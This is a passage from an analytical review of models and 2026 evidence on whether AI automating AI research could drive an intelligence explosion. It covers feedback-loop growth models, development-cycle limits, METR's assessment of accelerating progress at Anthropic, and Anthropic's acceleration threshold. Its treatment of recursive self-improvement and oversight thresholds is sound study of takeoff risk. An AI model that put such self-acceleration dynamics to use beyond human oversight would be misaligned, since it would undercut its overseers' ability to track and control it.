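Even the explosion in this second simulation takes about 40 years, although the feedback is strong. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. An explosion occurs if Φ is above 1, and here it is 2.06. In the simplest equation with such feedback, growth becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With initial growth of 4.2% a year, that is about 22 years, and weak links make it longer. If growth started at 42% a year, the same formula would give about two years.

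The two models give such different dates partly because they start at different speeds. Jones and Tonetti's feedback passes through the whole economy, which grows by a few percent a year. Davidson and colleagues model AI software and hardware separately, and by their figures software efficiency and the stock of AI computing power have each been roughly tripling every year. A threefold gain in either does not make AI three times as useful at work, but the software and hardware loops still start much faster than GDP figures would suggest.

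The weak-link simulations also depend on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, and call this "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

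### How fast AI must take over the remaining tasks

Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. As AI labour becomes abundant, each extra unit adds less because the tasks that only people can do limit output, so the loops weaken as they run. But the bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

The standard formula for combining tasks gives a rough idea of the minimum speed. The following derivation and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. For the loops to keep their strength, AI's share of the value of all tasks must not fall. Let f be the fraction of tasks that AI does. The condition is then

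growth rate of f/(1 − f) = (1 − σ) × growth rate of AI labour relative to human labour

If AI labour grows tenfold a year and σ is 0.5, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks has to rise 3.2-fold a year. Starting from 20%, AI would have to do 44% of tasks after one year, 71% after two and 89% after three. With σ at 0.3, it would have to do 56% after one year and 86% after two.

The share of tasks done by machines in American business rose from 72% in 2000 to 81% in 2023, by ChatGPT's estimates. In the example with σ at 0.5, that much automation would have to happen in about five months. This might be possible for work done on a computer, where the same system can learn many jobs and companies can copy it at once, but it is much harder to imagine for work that needs robots.

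The required speed of automation depends on how fast AI labour grows, so an accelerating explosion needs automation to accelerate too. If automation falls behind, AI's share shrinks and growth slows until automation can keep up. The slow spread of AI into new kinds of work would then set the pace, even if chips were plentiful.

Research is also limited by the need to divide the work among people or AI systems and combine the results. Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible, since no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

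Trammell adds the technology for coordinating research as a separate input, such as software that lets teams of AI agents work on one project. If coordination improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion proceeds as in the usual models. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automating research might raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which case applies. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring the size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

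### AI that is good mainly at AI research

An AI could be excellent at improving algorithms without being much use to a hospital or a building firm. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that speed up algorithmic research "narrow capabilities" and those that raise economic output "broad capabilities". The software loop needs only narrow capabilities, so it could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little.

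The economic loop needs broad capabilities because customers pay for AI that is useful to them. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, an AI that could do all of software research and nothing else would add nothing to the other three terms, so the sum would be exactly 1. If AI also did a twentieth of the work elsewhere, the sum would be 1.33. Whether progress accelerates in the model therefore depends on a small amount of ability outside software, especially in hardware research.

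Narrow capabilities might improve faster than broad ones because some work is much easier to check. An AI can test thousands of versions of a program and keep the fastest, but it is harder to tell whether the AI handled a business negotiation well. Improvement in hard-to-check work may also need data that better algorithms cannot supply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to include mathematics and much of programming as well as AI research, so it would have economic effects, but very uneven ones.

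They add a term to the condition for acceleration to show how progress in algorithmic efficiency and progress in broad capabilities could diverge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the combined strength of the feedback in algorithmic research is 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, and that each 1% gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their progress slows while algorithmic progress speeds up.

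A narrow acceleration could also stall within AI research. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. No improvement to that stage can cut the total by more than half, so further progress has to come from the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to cause temporary growth spurts. But a narrow system might discover something that helps everywhere, such as a method that lets AI learn new jobs from very little data.

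There is little evidence so far of broad economic gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies do not have to wait for such gains, because investors provide most of the money they spend. The economic loop can therefore run for a time on expected income, but investors will eventually want to see that income.

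Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the common industry view that AI will change the economy mainly through research. In the network model, automating a production task outside AI and chips adds almost twice as much to the sum as automating a research task, which gives Epoch's argument some support.

A delay in broad automation would not delay the dangers from narrow AI abilities as much. Jones points out that one broken link can do great damage to a system in which every link is essential. Long before AI has much effect on economic growth, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

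## The view that the length of the development cycle sets the limit

A better training method doesn't speed up AI research until a company has trained a model with it, tested the model and put it to work. Most of the equations behind the other three views leave out this delay. If the development cycle can't shrink below some minimum length, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however strong the feedback. It could still grow extremely fast, depending on how short the cycle gets and how much capability each cycle adds.

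### Growth in steps

Ord compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can be amplified again, so at 30 metres the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Those steps are short enough that a smooth equation describes the feedback well enough, whereas one step in AI development can take months.

If AI improves in steps of fixed length, its ability can't become infinite in finite time, as it can in some smooth models. One such model is dA/dt = A², where A is an AI's ability to improve AI. If A starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time 1. If the same rule is applied in steps of length 1, each step adds A² to A. The values are then 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and the fifth step takes A past three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is always finite, because each step adds a finite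 amount and only finitely many steps fit before any given date. The same is true of any rule that gives a finite gain per step, as long as the steps keep the same length.

The steps might get shorter, however. Ord writes T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the generation times of successive cycles and proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time.
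- The gains from successive cycles add up to more than any fixed number. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many cycles. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many cycles finish by some date, and A passes every finite level before then.

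A reaches infinity at a finite date only if both conditions hold, however easily one of them is met. Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n years. The cycles shrink towards zero, but the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity at a finite date, even if each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and A reaches infinity within it even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A.

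Ord uses these two cases to show how sharp the boundary is, but they also show that the boundary is a poor guide to pace. If A starts at 1, the first process takes it to a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years. In the second process, A is only about 3 by then and is still about a hundred years from reaching infinity.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The best-known example of shrinking cycles goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster. When computers double in speed, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total is

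2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. Both of Ord's conditions hold, because the times have a finite sum and the doublings have no limit.

Solomonoff's model is smooth and includes the money spent on machines. At a fixed annual budget, falling computing costs buy more artificial computer scientists, who make the costs fall faster. If the budget can initially buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He still thought the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold during the 11.1 years in the second case.

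Suppose, for illustration, that a minimum cycle length prevents any doubling from taking less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before. The fifth also takes three months, so at the end of year 4 speed is 32 times its starting value, whereas without the minimum it would be infinite. Speed then doubles four times a year, a 16-fold increase, and reaches 512 times its starting value by the end of year 5.

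The minimum length produces this steady rate only because each cycle brings the same proportional gain. If each three-month cycle quadrupled speed, growth would settle at 256-fold a year. If the gain per cycle kept rising, growth would keep accelerating even though the cycles stayed three months long. A minimum cycle length therefore prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it limits the growth rate only if the gain per cycle is also limited. Ord thinks a fixed proportional gain is quite plausible, though no measurements show that gains would stay fixed.

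### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capability going to infinity in finite time, so any minimum cycle length rules one out. Ord instead distinguishes singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, from merely super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential curve.

Smooth equations rarely show the difference. The usual equation makes dA/dt proportional to A raised to some power, and any power above 1 makes A infinite in finite time, a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives an exception just above that boundary. Its equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) produces double-exponential growth, exp(e^t − 1), which is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithmic factor brings back the singularity, at time 1.

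Moravec's formulas also show that singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, can be slower for a long time than growth that never reaches infinity. With a power of 1.1, x starts at 1, reaches about 1,000 at time 5, and becomes infinite at time 10. In the version that never reaches infinity, x has passed 10^64 by time 5. A government that had to respond by then would care much more about the second case.

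In smooth models, growth can be super-exponential without reaching a singularity only if it follows a rather special equation. When improvements arrive in steps, this kind of growth requires only that proportional gains rise and that the generation time doesn't shrink to zero fast enough to produce a singularity. Ord therefore considers it the default form of explosive growth.

Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, which can fall even when generation time stays constant. Suppose each generation takes three months to train, but the first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times and the third 16 times. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks. A chart of these doubling times would appear to be heading for zero, but there would be no singularity. Ord therefore wants companies to track generation times separately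 and suggests that governments could require leading companies to report them.

Even good measurements could not show whether a singularity was coming, because both of Ord's conditions depend on all future cycles. If the monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, and this pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but would not lead to a singularity.

Some measures could also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI's reliability at a certain kind of task rises from 99% to 100%, the average time between its failures at that task becomes infinite, but it may still be poor at other tasks.

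### Shortening the training run

Whether development cycles could shrink indefinitely depends partly on training time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that retraining would slow an acceleration but not stop it. When training efficiency doubles, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. The note's central estimate is that the pace of software research doubles after about five doublings of efficiency. To halve the whole cycle, the company also has to halve the training time, which uses one more doubling, so the pace of AI progress doubles after about six doublings instead of five.

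In an extreme case where one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, retraining means that two doublings are needed. Retraining therefore slows the most explosive scenarios the most.

The delay matters more if automation comes suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. In a simple spreadsheet model, one set of assumptions leads to infinite capability in 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, or 10 months if it lasts 30 days. Forethought concludes that if training runs initially take three months, an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless improvements that need no retraining are large.

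The model reaches infinity even with retraining because nothing in it stops training time from falling to zero. Ord accepts that cycles could become much shorter but thinks each kind of cycle would reach a minimum length. One reason, according to Trammell, is that training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten this sequence. In a hypothetical case where these calculations took up a tenth of a three-month run, extra chips alone could never cut the run below about nine days.

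Testing could also take up more of the cycle. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner, and lists rising validation costs among the factors that could slow long-term growth.

### Cycles that take seconds

Some improvements already have very short cycles. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding (the prompts and tools around the model) in seconds. If agents could keep improving this way, it would hardly matter that training a model takes at least weeks.

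Ord replies that scaffolding is a tiny part of what makes an AI better at AI research, so the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Such a loop fails the boundlessness condition of his theorem. For example, if the first redesign made an agent 10% better and each further redesign brought half the previous percentage gain, infinitely many redesigns would make it only about 21% better.

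Scaffolding would then act like the fast variable in a fast-slow system. It would quickly settle near the best design for the current model and improve again when a new model arrived, so the training cycle would set the pace of progress. This would also explain how agents can visibly improve every day while a year's progress depends on a few large training runs.

The reply is reasonable for scaffolding alone, but Ord offers no measurement of how soon the gains run out. A company can also change other things without a full training run. Forethought lists better prompts and tools, cheaper ways to run a model, and perhaps fine-tuning, and according to the note, large gains of this kind could make a very fast takeoff possible. When Davidson and Houlden counted improvements made after the main training run, their estimate of r rose from 2.8 to 4, which is more than a tiny contribution. Much of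 that increase would come from fine-tuning and other work that takes longer than seconds but could still take far less than three months.

### Four phases of a takeoff

If the cycle has a minimum length and each cycle brings a fixed proportional gain, Ord expects a takeoff to go through four phases, which he numbers from 0:

- In phase 0, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
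- In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work. The cycle gets shorter, so the growth rate rises.
- In phase 2, the cycle has reached its minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher machine pace.
- In phase 3, improvements run out and capability levels off.

A smooth equation with a singularity could describe phase 1 well and then fail. In the earlier example, the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after about 23 months. Suppose that each doubling is one cycle and that no cycle can take less than a month. The first eight doublings still take 15 and a half months, as they did without the limit. After that, software efficiency doubles every month, and by month 23 it is about 50,000 times what it was at the start.

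The length of phase 2 depends on how much improvement is left and on how short the development cycle has become. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimate that software has thirteen orders of magnitude of improvement left, which is about 43 doublings. At one doubling per cycle, that takes nearly 11 years if a cycle lasts three months, but only 10 months if it lasts a week. Ord makes a good case that the cycle has some minimum length, but the consequences depend mostly on what that length is, and he doesn't estimate it.

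He also doesn't find the absence of a singularity reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, each year would still bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### A reproduction number with a delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps time continuous but adds a delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and its effect on further research. Burtsev measures capability, x, on a logarithmic scale, by how much cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of tasks equally well. In slightly simplified notation, the equation is

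dx/dt = b × f(x now) × exp(Φ(x a time τ ago))

Here b is the basic pace of research without AI feedback. The function f falls as research gets harder, and Φ (phi) rises as AI contributes more. Research gets harder immediately, but AI's contribution depends on the models that existed one cycle ago.

Whether a small improvement grows or fades depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic:

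R = χa / h

The factor a measures how strongly better AI raises research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that gain left after review, testing and integration into the next system. The denominator h, which Burtsev writes as σ, measures how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If a = 3, χ = 0.5 and h = 1, then R is 1.5, so the gain that carries over to the next system is 50% larger than the added difficulty. Improvements amplify from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

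The delay does not affect R, but it does affect how fast amplification happens. Suppose progress runs at a pace v and a small extra gain grows at a rate λ (here a growth rate, not the penalty for parallel research). Burtsev's equation then requires

λ + vh = vha/h × χ × e^(−λτ) = vhR × e^(−λτ)

When v is very large, the single λ on the left hardly matters, and what remains is 1 = R × e^(−λτ). The growth rate therefore approaches

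λ = ln(R)/τ

The limit is the rate at which a gain grows if it is multiplied by R once per cycle. For R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the rate is 0.81 a year, and the gain doubles in about 10 months. If the cycle is a tenth of a year, the gain doubles in about two months. Adding researchers or chips can raise the rate to this limit but not past it.

Such growth can still be super-exponential because x is logarithmic. Each time an extra gain in x doubles, the corresponding cost advantage is squared, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold and then 16-fold.

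The delay only sets the pace when research is already moving very fast. In the same equation with R = 1.5, if progress over one six-month cycle makes further research 10% harder, an extra gain takes about eight years to double. Cutting the delay to a tenth of a year only reduces this to about seven years. If research becomes 20 times harder over one cycle, the doubling time is about 13 months, close to the 10-month limit. A shorter development cycle would therefore speed up a fast takeoff a great deal but a slow one only a little.

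### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev simulates five cases on a scale where today's capability is 0 and the best that current methods allow is 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, a figure he bases on surveys of experts. The cases differ only in the strength of feedback, a, and the delay is always six months.

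The last column of the table comes from solving his equations again with the delay set to zero, which the paper does not do.

| Scenario | Feedback strength a | Years to AGI | From AGI to ASI | From AGI to ASI with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 years | 72 years |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 53 years | 53 years |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 years | 11.4 years |
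| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 5.4 months | 5 days |

These results are not forecasts, because Burtsev assumes the positions of AGI and ASI, the strength of feedback and the rate at which research gets harder. He says that no direct estimates of the last two exist. The delay from the development cycle makes almost no difference in the first three rows, but in the last row it lengthens the transition from days to months.

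Feedback can matter even when R never rises above 1. In the smooth scaling case, where R is always below 1, AGI arrives almost three years earlier than without feedback and ASI about 22 years earlier. In every scenario, R falls towards zero as capability approaches the fixed limit. A new kind of architecture could raise that limit and start another rapid episode.

The 24-year baseline also affects how important the delay looks. If basic research were four times as fast, all the durations in the no-delay version would be a quarter as long, but a six-month cycle would still take six months. The delay would then hold back progress in more of the scenarios.

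Burtsev extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7, too low for amplification, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. The combined R is 1.1, so improvements amplify across the pair. Of his three illustrative networks, the one with closed laboratories has the shortest delay, at 0.3 years, but takes the longest to get from AGI to ASI, at about six years. An open network with a delay of 0.5 years and less research effort takes under three years, because improvements spread between laboratories and return to the ones that made them.

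## How strong the software loop is now

In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason. The same autumn, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI doesn't yet help AI research enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Both findings could be right, because a loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep raising it.

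### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate the three factors in their condition for acceleration: the returns to research (r), the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. The product of these factors is the software loop's gain with hardware held fixed. Like Burtsev's reproduction number, it has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

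For the first factor, they divide two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have research staff and the computing power for experiments, so the ratio is 1. For the third, they compare the scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (2.7), or about 4.5 points per doubling.

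They have almost no evidence on the second factor, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1 × (second factor) × 6.5 > 1

The second factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Gaining a point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, and with returns of 1, keeping up the pace after that gain takes 15% more research effort. If the better model adds more than that to research effort, the next point comes sooner.

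### Where the 9% comes from

To see how close AI is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

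4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% per point. Multiplying the three factors then gives a loop gain of about 0.56. To reach 1, staff would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and it comes from people using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The table repeats their calculation with lower estimates and keeps their assumption that AI gave no help at the start.

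| Source of the estimate | Productivity with AI | Gain per index point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, low end | 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| METR's survey of technical workers, high end | 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| Anthropic's staff | 4 times | 9.1% | 0.56 |

Even these numbers may overstate the loop, because they describe people's output and research also needs computing power for experiments.

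The 9% estimate could also be too low, because it averages over all 16 points and recent models probably help much more per point than early ones did. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

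The threshold is uncertain too. In one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If efficiency tripled but research effort grew fivefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%. The calculation therefore gives a reason to doubt that the loop is already self-sustaining, but not a strong one.

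### A second estimate from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the second factor from company accounts. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, adding 1% more AI researchers should raise research effort by 1% times AI's share of that budget. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training a model and running it implies that one index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers.

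They don't carry the calculation through, but their formula implies that if a point is worth 30% more AI researchers, running AI has to take up about half of all research spending before each point raises research effort by 15%. At the low end of the range, running AI would have to take up all research spending. Even the 9% figure would require a share of roughly 30% to 60%.

No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be only a few per cent. The increase does show that OpenAI finds this work worth a rapidly growing amount of scarce computing power.

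The spending estimate is no more reliable than the productivity one. It relies on a study that predates coding agents, and companies may underspend on AI researchers while still learning how to use them.

### Asking researchers how much AI helps

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026). Staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway, and the median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain to have been somewhat lower.

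Such answers may be unreliable. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

METR (2026) raised this problem in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a different staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

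Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a much lower guess, with low confidence. It puts the effect at the equivalent of all staff working about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, and predicts that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. In the calculation above, 1.55 would mean a gain of less than 3% per point.

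A trial like the one in 2025 would be harder to run now. METR's February 2026 progress report describes a follow-up with newer tools whose results were unreliable because of selection effects. Developers who expected a lot of help from AI were reluctant to take part, or to submit tasks that they might have to do without it. Such a trial tends to lose the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it probably underestimates the gain.

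### Records of code and research decisions

Company records don't rely on people to judge themselves accurately. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

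A reader commenting on an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, considers a case where coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding then took no time at all, researchers would produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they have changed what they do, for example by writing tools or testing ideas that used to be too much trouble. This extra work has some value, but probably less than the work people chose to do when coding took longer.

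Anthropic also tests how well Claude does parts of the research. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But this task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it doesn't test the separate skill of choosing a goal.

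In a second, more direct test of that choice, Favaro and Clark took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models proposed a next step based on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. The researcher had chosen badly in every case, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though it still depends on a Claude model as judge.

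In a longer project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

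Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% was the easiest and least important work, research as a whole may have sped up much less than one would expect from this increase.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These records describe how AI helps research, but the loop also depends on whether that research produces better models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on this.

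Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

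The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which includes models the company has not released. METR fitted one rate of progress for March 2024 through October 2025 and another for the period since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

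Including the unreleased models changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7. He thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with progress at the usual pace before and after it, because they continue along the steeper line. The public models alone would leave that possibility open.

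Other choices in the analysis give from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. METR also says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

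*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant to the view that computing power sets the pace, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can see only the conclusion.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025.

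Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for a share below half. Researchers who work faster need more experiments, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to expand its computing power for experiments at the same time. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. AI would then account for a little under half of the speed-up. The 80% could therefore be too high, but this is unproven because Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives.

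The software loop is strong if AI labour produced most of the gains by itself. If the gains needed a matching supply of chips, progress also depends on the economic loop, and a chip shortage would slow it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, proposes an explanation for the recent speedup in AI progress that needs hardly any feedback. The best score on the public index started rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Most of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the first break, because agents were not good enough then. The second may have come from Anthropic adopting the same training method, large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

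This explanation fits the timing well and would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies are included. But the same pattern could have two different causes, and METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist did not.

The industry's overall trend is less dramatic than Anthropic's. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. That beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. One or two models are too few to establish a new trend.

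A trend can also steepen when a faster company takes the lead, even if no company has sped up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. Todd also considers chance, catching up and extra training compute as explanations for faster benchmark gains.

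A different measure does point to faster progress across the industry. The length of the tasks AI can complete by itself, measured by how long they take people, used to double every seven months. Favaro and Clark put the recent doubling time at about four months. On the logarithmic scale that Epoch AI uses to test for acceleration, the recent growth is 1.75 times as fast.

### Anthropic's threshold

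Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and the doubling must be plausibly due to AI doing research, not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

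In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted public report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

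The amended statement is compatible with METR's estimate, since the policy counts both expected and observed progress. But METR thinks a doubling has probably happened already, mostly because of AI, whereas Anthropic does not say that its current models have caused one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

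Neither of the policy's conditions requires the loop to sustain itself. A single doubling due to AI would be enough, even if progress got no faster after that.

### Twice as fast with a loop gain of one half

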